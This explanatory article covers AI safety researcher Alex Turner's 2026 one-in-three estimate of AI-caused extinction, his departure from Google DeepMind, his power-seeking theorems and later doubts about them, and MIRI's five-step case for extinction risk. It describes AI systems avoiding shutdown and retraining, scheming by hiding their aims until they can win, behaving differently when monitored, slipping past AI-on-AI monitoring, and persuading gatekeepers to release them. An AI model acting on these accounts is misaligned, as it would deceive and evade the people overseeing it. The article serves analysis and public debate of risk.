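# Alex Turner's October 2026 warning about superintelligence and human extinction

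## What Alex Turner said in New Delhi, and who he is

Alex Turner is an AI safety researcher who worked at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, until June 2026. On 23 October 2026 he told an audience in New Delhi that there is a one-in-three chance of AI killing humanity within ten years. He also said that superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, could be 12 to 18 months away. News outlets in English, Spanish and Hindi reported the one-in-three figure the same day.

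Turner spoke at the NDTV World Summit, a two-day conference that the Indian broadcaster NDTV held under the theme "A World Between Orders". Before the event, the Indian news agency IANS reported in *NDTV World Summit to convene global dialogue for 'A World Between Orders'* (2026) that the governor of India's central bank and the founder of the brokerage Zerodha would be among those attending, and that Prime Minister Narendra Modi was due to take part. Turner seems to have tailored his remarks to this general audience of politicians and business people, drawing comparisons with gig work, cigarettes and oil.

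### The one-in-three figure

NDTV recorded the session, and EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) draws on that recording. It reports that Turner put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, said that nobody would have to tell an AI to do it, and added, "It depends on what we do next."

Those seven words are the only ones on the risk itself that EconoTimes quotes directly. It paraphrases the figure, as does Spencer (2026) in *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade*, a piece for the celebrity news site RadarOnline. *Una probabilidad entre tres de que la IA provoque la extinción humana* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster's Spanish service, puts the figure in quotation marks, but the quotation is a translation of a remark taken from NDTV. Jagran's Hindi report, *'अगले 10 सालों में इंसान को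 खत्म कर सकता है AI'* (2026), gives the figure as 33 per cent, which looks slightly more precise than one in three. These reports agree on the number, and NDTV put it in its headline.

EconoTimes relays a report by NDTV Profit, the broadcaster's business channel, that Turner described his one-in-three estimate as an intuitive judgement from his experience in AI safety and not as the output of a formal model. That account is second-hand, but the estimate is in any case a subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person believes something. Nobody could have measured it as a frequency, since humanity has not gone extinct before.

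Turner qualified his estimate by saying "It depends on what we do next". This could mean that the risk is one in three if AI companies carry on as they are, and lower if they change course. Or one in three may already be his average over the courses they might take. Jagran's wording, that the chance stands at 33 per cent "for now", fits the first reading better.

### Superintelligence in 12 to 18 months

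The remark about timing got much less coverage. EconoTimes, Jagran and RT en Español all leave it out, although a forecast of superintelligence by early 2028 would seem to be news. It is safest to treat "12 to 18 months" as a paraphrase. The word "could" also matters, because someone can say that superintelligence could arrive within 18 months and still think that it probably won't.

The claim also depends on how capable an AI the speaker has in mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to popularize the word. Salim (2024), in *What is AI superintelligence?*, credits the book with spreading the idea that AI systems more capable than humans might take over the world and destroy humanity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar. It usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.

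Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the laboratory Turner had just left, defines AGI more strictly, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. In an interview around India's AI summit, which Outlook Business published as *We Are at a Threshold Moment*, he said AGI was perhaps five to eight years away and complained that current models are still inconsistent from one task to another. Turner told his audience that superintelligence, a higher bar, might arrive within a year and a half. Definitions probably don't explain the whole gap between the two forecasts, but they may explain some of it, because a system could outclass every human at research and still fail Hassabis's test by being bad at something ordinary.

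### The reasons he gave

Turner's central point was that a capable AI system with a task is enough to create the danger, even if nobody gives it a harmful instruction. Several outlets printed his warning next to one from Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, who said in a September interview that AI is powerful enough to contribute to events that kill a billion people. As RT en Español quotes him, Gates, unlike Turner, was describing people with bad intentions using the latest AI tools, and he thought it would be quite difficult to get from a billion deaths to everyone.

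To explain how that could go wrong, Turner compared AI agents, which are systems that carry out a job over many steps with little supervision, to gig workers. According to Jagran, the only one of these reports to include the comparison, his point was that someone gives the agent a goal and the agent sets about achieving it. Trouble starts when it does so in a way its makers never imagined. This reasonably describes how an agent might delete the wrong files or break into a system it wasn't supposed to access. Human extinction is a far more extreme outcome, and neither Jagran nor EconoTimes records Turner explaining how such failures could lead to it. His earlier research offered a well-known mathematical argument for one possible step, that capable systems might tend to seek power, though he has since come to doubt how much the argument shows.

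He also argued that developers do not fully understand the systems they build. The reason is how models are trained. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. In a training run, computers repeatedly feed the model data, measure how far its output is from a target, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Engineers choose the data, the target and the size of the model, but they do not write its behaviour, and they largely learn what a new model can do by trying it. Turner said, in EconoTimes' paraphrase, that researchers may struggle to anticipate what emerges from large training runs, or to keep the resulting systems in line with human intentions. The second problem is known as alignment, which means making a system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend.

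Developers who cannot work out a system's behaviour from its parameters can test it instead. Spencer and Jagran both report two reasons Turner gave for distrusting such tests. First, AI may behave differently when it can tell that someone is monitoring it. A model that can tell a test from real use might pass every test without showing its developers how it behaves in real use. Second, some laboratories already use one AI system to check another's work, which people used to do. Jagran then asks who is accountable if the monitoring system makes a mistake or misses an important signal. Two systems from the same laboratory could also miss the same problems.

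Only Spencer reports that Turner warned of an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. If Turner did say this, it would help explain the figure of 12 to 18 months. People who expect superintelligence very soon generally expect progress to accelerate, and don't think the ordinary pace would be fast enough.

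Turner said that tobacco firms had lied about lung cancer and oil firms about climate change, and Spencer quotes him as adding, "now part of big AI says these risks are fake." Jagran omits the word "part" and reports that Turner accused the big AI companies in general of hiding the truth about their products. The narrower version is more defensible, because some of the loudest warnings of extinction in the weeks before the summit had come from inside a leading AI company. The analogy is still weak in one respect. Tobacco and oil companies denied harms that scientists had already measured, whereas the harm Turner has in mind has not happened, and a person can doubt it in good faith.

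He proposed slowing the largest training runs at the leading companies to give safety researchers more time. Smaller laboratories and ordinary businesses would carry on as usual.

### The Guardian essay

Turner had used the "one in three" figure before New Delhi. EconoTimes traces it to the Guardian of 14 September 2026, where he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three and, at least in that passage, gave no time horizon. EconoTimes describes the piece as an opinion essay, so the words were Turner's own rather than a reporter's summary of an interview. The Guardian may also have run a news story alongside it. RT en Español's report on Turner's call for "urgent measures" to stop AI from taking control of key infrastructure and government functions links to a Guardian article of the same date in the technology section rather than the opinion section.

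An AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control that humans cannot reverse. It might lead to extinction, the death of every human, but people could also live on with no say while AI systems run the power grids, armies and ministries. Extinction through takeover is therefore a narrower outcome than takeover itself and ought to be less likely, and a ten-year limit should lower the probability further. Yet Turner gave the same probability for takeover in September as for extinction within a decade in October. He may have become more pessimistic in between, he may think that a takeover would almost certainly come soon and kill everyone, or he may have been less precise on stage than in writing.

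The essay appeared amid similar warnings. Five days earlier, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) covered a public post by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Many people read the post as either a public-relations blunder or fear marketing in the weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Axios took neither view and pointed out that prominent figures had been saying much the same for years. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who did much of the early work on neural networks, has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20 per cent.

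Turner's estimate of one in three is higher than Hinton's range and Musk's highest figure. Hubinger's "over 10 per cent" is only a minimum, so it is consistent with Turner's estimate but does not support a figure that high.

Turner is easy to confuse with Bilal Chughtai, another former Google DeepMind researcher, who issued his own warning the same week. A Reuters story about Chughtai ran in a Pakistani newspaper under a headline that could also describe Turner, *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026).

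### From Berkeley to Google DeepMind

Before he joined Google, Turner worked for years with Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Turner interned at the centre for several summers and then did a postdoctoral fellowship there. Russell was long one of the few senior academics to take seriously the idea that AI might end humanity. Turner has said that he valued Russell for this, so his own concern goes back well before the headlines of autumn 2026.

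He then worked as a research scientist at Google DeepMind until 9 June 2026, and is now an independent alignment researcher. Turner (2026) wrote in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he was unemployed and had not joined another AI company. It is hard to suspect him of fear marketing, as happened with Hubinger's post, because he has no AI product to promote. His background makes his views good evidence about how laboratories train and check their models, but much weaker evidence about whether civilisation survives the next ten years, because nobody has relevant experience of that.

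### Why he left Google

Turner left Google over military use and surveillance, not to warn about extinction, as headlines calling him an "ex-Google researcher" may suggest. He explained his reasons in a long first-person essay, which EconoTimes dates to 15 July 2026, and in the shorter essay about the Pentagon deal, which does not mention extinction. Hinton, by contrast, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI.

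His campaign began in January 2026, after officers of the US Department of Homeland Security shot two people dead. Turner objected to Google selling cloud services to the relevant parts of the department and looked for a way to stop it. Within weeks his campaign widened to the Pentagon, which was pressing AI companies to hand over their models for "all lawful use". In practice, this meant no special limits on lethal autonomous weapons or on mass surveillance inside the United States. Anthropic refused to drop such limits, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk. OpenAI signed and said its contract protected the same limits, although some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

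When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, the terms ruled out any military or intelligence use of its technology, according to Hassabis. In 2018 DeepMind pledged not to take part in developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, and Google published AI principles that year that excluded weapons and surveillance that broke international norms. Google removed those exclusions in February 2025, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. Hassabis said afterwards that the principles had not changed. Turner pointed out on an internal channel that the two statements could not both be true.

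Turner wrote a 25-page counterproposal, with contract language and oversight mechanisms that Google could have offered the Pentagon instead, and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Relatively junior employees reviewed it first, and the senior staff never got back to him. He also had lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and hoped that Dean would threaten to resign. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge as an individual. He later signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, but Turner guesses that he never threatened to resign.

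Google signed the contract a few weeks after Turner sent in the counterproposal. The company made no internal announcement, and Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 one night. The contract is classified, and his claim that it has even fewer restrictions than OpenAI's is based on press reports. By early August Dean had left Google too, though no public information links his departure to the deal.

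This is Turner's account, and he clearly feels let down by people he used to admire, including Hassabis and Russell. His conclusion was more about institutions than individuals. He wrote that well-meaning people inside a company do not reliably hold firm under pressure, so society needs binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve and, eventually, legislation.

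## Turner's research on power-seeking and his later doubts about it

Among AI safety researchers, Turner is best known for a mathematical theory of why capable AI systems might seek power, meaning resources, options or protection from shutdown that help with almost any goal. He developed it as a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and by 2024 he regretted much of the time he had spent on it. The one-in-three figure probably doesn't rest on the theory's theorems, which could not support a figure like that.

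### Power as a quantity

Before Turner's work, Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had each argued informally that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever their ultimate goals, because an agent without resources or electricity can achieve very little. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Sceptics, among them the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker, thought that people were projecting human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to show that the tendency could come from the structure of an agent's environment, without human-like instincts. The paper appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

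They use the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action. A reward function assigns a number to every state. The agent follows a policy, which picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount rate, $\gamma$, between 0 and 1.

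Turner and colleagues treat each reward function as a possible goal, and define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In symbols, the power of a state $s$ is

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the reward that an optimal agent can expect from state $s$ onwards if its reward function is $R$, and $\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over reward functions from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the starting state, because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

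Suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, its operators shut it down. If it goes right, it can choose one of three rooms to stay in permanently. Suppose also that only these four end states matter, and that the reward for each is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each end state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal three times out of four. The robot doesn't need to fear death for this to hold, because three of the four end states are on the right.

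The same numbers determine the power of each position. A robot in the shutdown state gets the reward there, which averages 1/2. At the junction it gets the best of three draws, which averages 3/4, so going right also counts as seeking power under the formula. With 99 rooms instead of three, going right would be optimal 99 times out of 100.

### The theorem and its symmetry condition

The general theorem does not need the strong assumption that rewards are drawn independently. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards. If the robot's four end states have rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 0, there are 24 ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. They call the full collection of shuffles an orbit. They say that "most" reward functions favour an option if, in every orbit, at least as many shuffles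 favour it as favour the alternative.

The main theorem covers agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. All that matters to such an agent is its long-run outcome, meaning the share of time it ends up spending in each state. The theorem compares a larger set of these outcomes with a smaller one. The symmetry condition is that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, so that swapping the labels of some states in pairs turns every outcome in the smaller set into an outcome in the larger. The outcomes in both sets must also share no states with the agent's other worthwhile options. If both conditions hold, then for most reward functions, in the sense just given, the larger set is at least as likely to contain the optimal outcome. In the robot's case, swapping the shutdown state with any one of the rooms satisfies the symmetry condition and leaves two rooms unmatched.

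Shutdown is an important special case. It is a single state that a system cannot leave, while staying on usually keeps several outcomes within reach. Turner and colleagues conclude that average-reward maximizers therefore tend to avoid shutdown. Their example is a position in the video game Pac-Man where turning left means dying to a ghost and every other direction leads to thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Most reward functions favour staying alive there, even though most of them don't resemble the game's actual scoring.

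The condition requires an exact copy, so it is hard to meet in a messy environment. Three identical rooms satisfy it easily, but irregular randomness can break it. Turner and colleagues left "almost similar" sets of outcomes to future work.

### What the theorem does not show

The theorem concerns optimal policies in small, fully specified worlds, whereas a company's AI model is a trained network that is rarely optimal at anything and sees only part of its surroundings. Turner and his colleagues acknowledged these differences and wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power. But in the same discussion, they suggested that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

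A larger problem, in hindsight, is that "most" counts every shuffle of the rewards equally, whereas AI companies try to choose good reward functions. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this too, and replied that it may be hard to specify a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be so, but it is a separate claim about engineering difficulty, which the theorem does not help to establish.

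The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the world. If the operators could shut the robot down in any of three places, and the modeller recorded these as three end states, each branch would be optimal half the time, even though nothing about the robot would have changed.

More power also doesn't always make a state worth visiting. Turner and colleagues constructed an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The second action is optimal for two thirds of uniformly drawn reward functions, because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals.

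Finally, the theory defines power in terms of one agent's options. A robot that avoids the off switch has not taken anything from anyone. An argument that power-seeking AI would cause human extinction must also show that one agent's power-seeking would disempower others, and Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand when this would happen. The philosopher David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to theorems of this type and applies them to recent examples.

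### Dropping the assumption of optimality

Turner's next paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), removed the requirement that agents be optimal. The paper covers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B. Turner and Tadepalli call the procedure retargetable from A to B if some shuffle turns every setting that leads to A into one that leads to B.

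If $n$ different shuffles each do this, and no two of them produce the same setting, then every orbit contains at least $n$ times as many settings that lead to B as settings that lead to A. This is because each setting that leads to A has $n$ partners that lead to B, and no two settings share a partner. For the robot at the fork, the three shuffles swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for each room in turn. This gives the full three-to-one ratio, whereas the earlier theorem guaranteed only that at least as many settings lead to a room as to shutdown.

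Even a simple procedure can be retargetable. In a simplified Pac-Man with three outcomes (death, a cherry or an apple), Turner and Tadepalli count two such rules as retargetable. One picks an outcome at random, and the other takes a number from one to six and chooses death only if the number is one. A rule that always chooses death is not retargetable, because no setting changes what it does.

They then considered Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to get past traps to collect treasure. DQN, an early algorithm for learning games by trial and error, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the reward cannot send it anywhere else. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, can explore the level, so changing the value of a key or a sword can change where it ends up. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that better training methods would generally be more retargetable,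 and that agents would start to seek power in the real world once the methods were good enough. If they were right, good behaviour in weak systems would be little evidence that stronger systems would also behave well.

The result is still a count of settings, and it doesn't show which ones developers will choose. It also needs a link between the reward a developer specifies and the goals a trained system ends up with. Turner and Tadepalli labelled that link speculation, and in a footnote they cited an essay Turner had written the same year that argued against assuming it.

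### Reward and what a trained system wants

Turner was already uneasy about the framework in September 2021, a few months before the first paper was presented at a conference. He said on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (2021) that maximizing an objective seemed an unnatural or improper way to get the alignment properties people want from a very powerful AI.

His 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* developed the point for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a score called reward, and changes as a result. Turner argued that a sufficiently smart system trained this way would not necessarily come to want reward, as many people assumed. In the common methods, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make behaviour that scored well more likely, and the reward sets how strong the adjustment is. This can happen without the model ever thinking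 about the score or pursuing it.

Turner gave a test to separate the two cases. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably rather get the reward without doing the task than do the task without getting the reward. If the task is to eat a pizza, it would skip the pizza and take the reward. Turner did not expect ordinary training to produce agents like that.

If he is right, the power-seeking theorems apply much less to real systems. They describe what is best for an agent that maximizes its reward function, but a trained system that has learned other habits and goals may not act that way. Those habits and goals could also be dangerous.

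Critics objected that the argument covers too few systems. According to the forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued with Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The dispute centres on systems that plan, such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. AlphaZero combines a learned judgement of positions with a search through possible moves, and given enough computation the search will find whatever wins. Turner replied that most of AlphaZero's strength came from the learned judgement, but he accepted that if a system got most of its results by searching directly for reward, then reward would be its target. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust behaviour directly and do not plan with a model of the world.

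In 2022, Turner reasoned that a system could not come to value reward early in training because it would not yet know what reward was. He has since conceded that a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen any existing tendency to pursue it. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously from standard training.

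### "Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong"

By March 2024, Turner's criticism had widened from one assumption to much of the field. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* ("x-risk" means existential risk), which began as a memo for a retreat, he wrote that AI alignment research rested partly on confused ideas, and that this worried him because activists and lobbyists in Washington were asking for policies based on them.

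One of the works he criticized was *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom had written that reinforcement learning typically creates systems that seek to maximize a reward signal, and that they would tend to seize control of the signal as they became more intelligent. Turner called this nonsense. He pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it, had become one of the best tools for making AI systems behave. He also blamed the confusion about reward for thousands of hours he had spent on power-seeking theorems.

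His main target was an argument for expecting AIs to scheme, which means hiding their real aims from their developers and behaving well until they have a chance to gain power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had argued that an AI could scheme in pursuit of almost any goal, while an honest AI needs fairly specific motives to score well in training. He concluded that there are "more" possible schemers and that, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

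Turner took his reply from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who applied the same reasoning to a network trained to add four-digit numbers from a small sample of sums. In practice, such networks learn to add, even though nearly all the functions that fit the sample get the remaining sums wrong. Someone who only counted functions would expect the network to memorize the sample and fail on everything else. Training does not pick at random from all the functions that fit the data, so counting them is a poor way to predict which one it will find.

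Turner noticed that this applied to his own work. "I'm kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments," he wrote in a footnote that linked to both power-seeking papers. The mathematics in them is still sound, but people wanted to infer from it that trained AI systems will probably seek power because most reward functions favour power-seeking. That inference has the same gap as Carlsmith's. Someone would have to show that the count of reward functions reflects how AI systems get their goals from training and the people who design it.

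Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic safety researcher, agreed that nobody can validly count functions. He said his own arguments had instead counted settings of a network's parameters or relied on a mathematical preference for simple programs. Turner replied that Hubinger himself agreed nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to count it effectively, and that the preference for simple programs has even less to do with neural networks. Turner seems to have the stronger argument about counting.

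It is less clear that rejecting the counting argument makes scheming unlikely. Turner wrote that the probability "plummets substantially" without the argument, and one commenter asked where the low probability was coming from. Someone who rejects a bad argument for scheming is left with whatever probability they assigned before hearing it, and Turner did not say much about what that probability should be.

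Other commenters on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* were divided. One basically agreed with the essay but put the chance of ordinary scaling producing a schemer at more like 5 per cent than 0.1 per cent. Another called the essay deeply confused, arguing that Bostrom was describing systems that keep learning as they act and pursue long-term results, and that chatbots trained on human ratings are therefore no counterexample. The same commenter thought it very unlikely that a system that would be dangerous as a perfect reward maximizer would become safe merely because its training was imperfect.

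### What he kept

Turner still worried about AI, and the 2024 essay lists four concerns: people turning AI models into agents and setting them to work on large-scale projects, competitive pressure to automate decisions across the economy, misuse by governments, and the concentration of power and wealth in opaque automated systems and their owners. He wanted developers to keep testing models for scheming, and he supported rules that would trigger specific countermeasures if anyone observed an AI seeking power by itself.

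He also purposely left out of his argument models that developers deliberately train to be autonomous. The argument covered models that learn mainly by predicting text and then receive light training on human ratings. A commenter asked about AI systems trained for a very long time to get results in varied tasks, with long chains of internal reasoning. Turner replied that this could be a very bad idea, because "you train for agency, you might well get agency", though he did not think it would lead to disaster by default. Another reply in the thread answers questions put to Turner, so he almost certainly wrote it. According to that reply, "our chances look not-great overall", but most of the danger lay in things other than language models scheming.

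### Training text as a cause of misalignment

In March 2025 Turner proposed a different way AI systems could acquire bad goals. Language models learn from text, some of it about how powerful AI will deceive and overthrow people. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, he suggested that a model might learn from such text what a powerful AI is like, and then behave that way when a developer trains it to act as an AI assistant. He wanted researchers to build a dataset for measuring the effect in existing models and to compare remedies at small scale. If the results held up, he wanted an industry laboratory to follow up at large scale.

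Unlike the theorems, this is a claim about how particular models learn from particular data, and an experiment can prove it wrong. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner said the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

Researchers have since tested it by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models misbehave noticeably more, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them. This is good evidence that the mechanism exists in small models, but it doesn't show how much the mechanism matters in the largest ones, which get far more training after learning from text.

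The idea is awkward for people who warn about AI, including Turner. One commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* expected others to use it as an easy way to mock them, by treating their speculation as the only real danger. Another thought self-censorship would make little difference among trillions of words of training text, and a third wanted websites to block the programs that collect it. If Turner is right, filtering or rebalancing the data would be more practical than silence, and developers could do it themselves.

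### Where the one-in-three figure comes from

Turner does not seem to have published a derivation of the one-in-three chance of extinction. The theorem papers contain no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. In his 2022 and 2024 essays, he mostly criticises particular reasons for expecting one, and in the 2025 post he proposes a mechanism but gives no probability of disaster. His resignation essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), is about Google's government contracts. This fits the second-hand report in EconoTimes that the figure was an intuitive judgement.

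His recent remarks are at least compatible with his earlier ones. In 2024 he saw no good evidence that language models would become an existential risk without someone giving them a large-scale task. His gig-worker comparison in New Delhi starts with someone giving an agent a goal, which matches the first worry on his 2024 list.

Turner has not explained why the risk should be so high. One plausible reason is that training has moved towards the case he set aside. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to produce agents that work through long tasks alone, so his 2024 argument covers less of what they build. His experience at Google may also have lowered his confidence that companies will act responsibly under pressure. But he has also written that alignment looks much easier than it did to him in mid-2022, and he has not said in print how he weighs these considerations. Three of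 his four worries in 2024 were about what people and institutions would do with AI, which would not necessarily lead to human extinction.

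## The case for a high risk of extinction

Turner hasn't published an argument for his figure of one in three, but other people who fear extinction have explained their reasoning at length. The best-known argument is in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the dangers of AI for more than two decades. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, gives a shorter version. It concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

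The argument has five steps, and each one assumes that the earlier ones have happened.

### 1. Developers build systems that outperform people

Leading AI companies say they want to build AI that can do anything a person can do. Bensinger and colleagues see no reason why progress would stop there. Once people have automated a mental task, computers have generally gone on to do it far better and faster than humans. In the board game Go, AI programs had never won a match against even the weakest professionals, and about a year later they never lost one to the strongest. MIRI's researchers expect something similar in science, business and war.

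The computer scientist Cal Newport says flatly in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI. That seems too confident, given that Axios reported huge leaps over the past year in the best models' autonomy, hacking and ability to speed up AI research.

A better objection is that this step may take too long. A program can practise Go against itself millions of times because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner, but it can't practise running a country that way. If everyone is to die within ten years, this step must finish early enough to leave time for the other four. MIRI's researchers are less definite about the timing than the book's title suggests. They would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be only "moderately surprised" if it were still two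 decades away.

### 2. Training shapes behaviour without fixing what a system aims at

Training adjusts a model based on what it does, regardless of why. A model might behave well because it has adopted its developers' purposes, or because it has picked up some other aim that happened to produce the same behaviour during training. The two cases could look identical until the model became much more capable or faced a new situation.

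When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking said that ChatGPT and Claude mostly seem to be trying to help, Soares answered with an analogy from the book. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left more descendants, but it gave people a taste for sugar and sex rather than an overriding desire for descendants. Those tastes helped people leave more descendants until they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence would similarly satisfy whatever it ended up wanting in ways its training never covered.

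The analogy between natural selection and AI training is imperfect. Developers can, to a limited extent, inspect a model's motives and correct the wrong ones, while natural selection involved no such inspection or correction. Language models also first learn from human writing, which is full of human values.

The most doubtful step in the argument is probably the one from aims that are slightly wrong to aims that would lead to everyone's death. Parents never pass on their values exactly, and this rarely ends in disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a child isn't vastly more powerful than everyone else, and that small errors matter more as power grows. That is plausible, but nobody has shown how large an error would have to be to cause extinction.

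### 3. A system with wrong aims has reason to gain resources and avoid correction

More money and computing power will usually help a system achieve its long-term goal, whatever that goal is. It won't achieve the goal if its developers switch it off or retrain it to pursue a different one. Turner tried to make this idea precise with his power-seeking theorems, but the informal argument doesn't depend on them. Bensinger and colleagues think superintelligence is very likely to be goal-directed. Companies also have a reason to make it goal-directed, because customers won't pay much for an agent that gives up at the first obstacle.

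The reasoning applies best to open-ended, long-term goals, and nobody knows how often training produces those. It is much weaker for limited goals. An agent whose goal is to finish a set of accounts by Tuesday has no use for a power station, and fighting its operators would only delay the work. An agent might also have a reason to do something and still not do it. Many people would be richer if they stole from their employers, but most don't steal, because they care about other things too.

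### 4. It acts once resistance would fail

A system that tried to seize control too early would lose, and its developers would retrain it or shut it down. A system that could plan ahead would therefore cooperate until it was strong enough to win.

According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of his TIME essay, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks four types of skill would be enough for such a system to kill everyone: hacking, persuading people to act on its behalf, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordination between many agents. He argues that companies already train for abilities very close to these.

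In 2002, Yudkowsky tried to test whether an AI could persuade a person to release it. According to The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, a person played an AI locked in a box and had two hours of online chat to convince a human gatekeeper to let it out. The gatekeepers knew that the "AI" was dangerous and had nothing to offer them, yet at least two released it. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a handful of volunteers with nothing real at stake, but it does count against the idea that a sensible person would simply refuse.

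The system might not have to seize much control. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2023) that AI would be most likely to kill people after they had deployed it everywhere and could no longer manage without it. He considered an AI that "comes out of the blue" a less likely cause.

This step makes the argument hard to test, because good behaviour today can't distinguish a well-meaning system from a hostile one waiting for its chance. But hostile systems would have to be almost perfectly patient. Many companies are building many versions, and the less capable ones would probably misjudge their chances or give themselves away, which would warn people.

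Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites that year's International AI Safety Report as finding that current systems cannot make humanity lose control. AI might therefore try to take control and fail before it is able to succeed, unless an intelligence explosion moves it through that stage too quickly for anyone to respond.

### 5. Humans die as a side effect or as an obstacle

Soares thinks that if powerful AI systems don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". For example, David Krueger, a former Cambridge professor who now campaigns against the race to superintelligence, told Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that AI systems might build so much computing infrastructure that the waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable. People could also be in the way, because they might switch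 the system off or build a rival. The feared methods are mostly familiar, such as biological or nuclear weapons and attacks on the infrastructure that keeps people alive.

Killing every human is much harder than killing most of them. Researchers from RAND, an American policy research organization, examined whether AI could do it through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, but not whether it would try. They reported in Scientific American that it would be very hard, though they couldn't completely rule it out. UnHerd (2026) makes the same point more loosely, noting that humanity has already survived ice ages, plagues and nuclear bombs. RAND's work is the better evidence, because surviving an ice age doesn't show that humanity could survive an AI that hunted down survivors.

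A superintelligence that had defeated humanity might also have no need to kill anyone. Krueger himself describes futures in which people survive at the edge of a society run by AI, treated like pets or farm animals. Christiano, as quoted by Axios, warns that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment and that "most people could die", which would be a catastrophe but not extinction.

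The ten-year limit makes this step even harder. An AI system that killed everyone before robots could run power stations and chip factories would soon stop working. In interviews in the spring and early summer of 2026, Krueger expected superhuman AI within about four years and superhuman robotics within perhaps another four. On that timetable, AI might depend on people until around 2034, only two years before Turner's ten-year limit.

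### Why nobody has to want it

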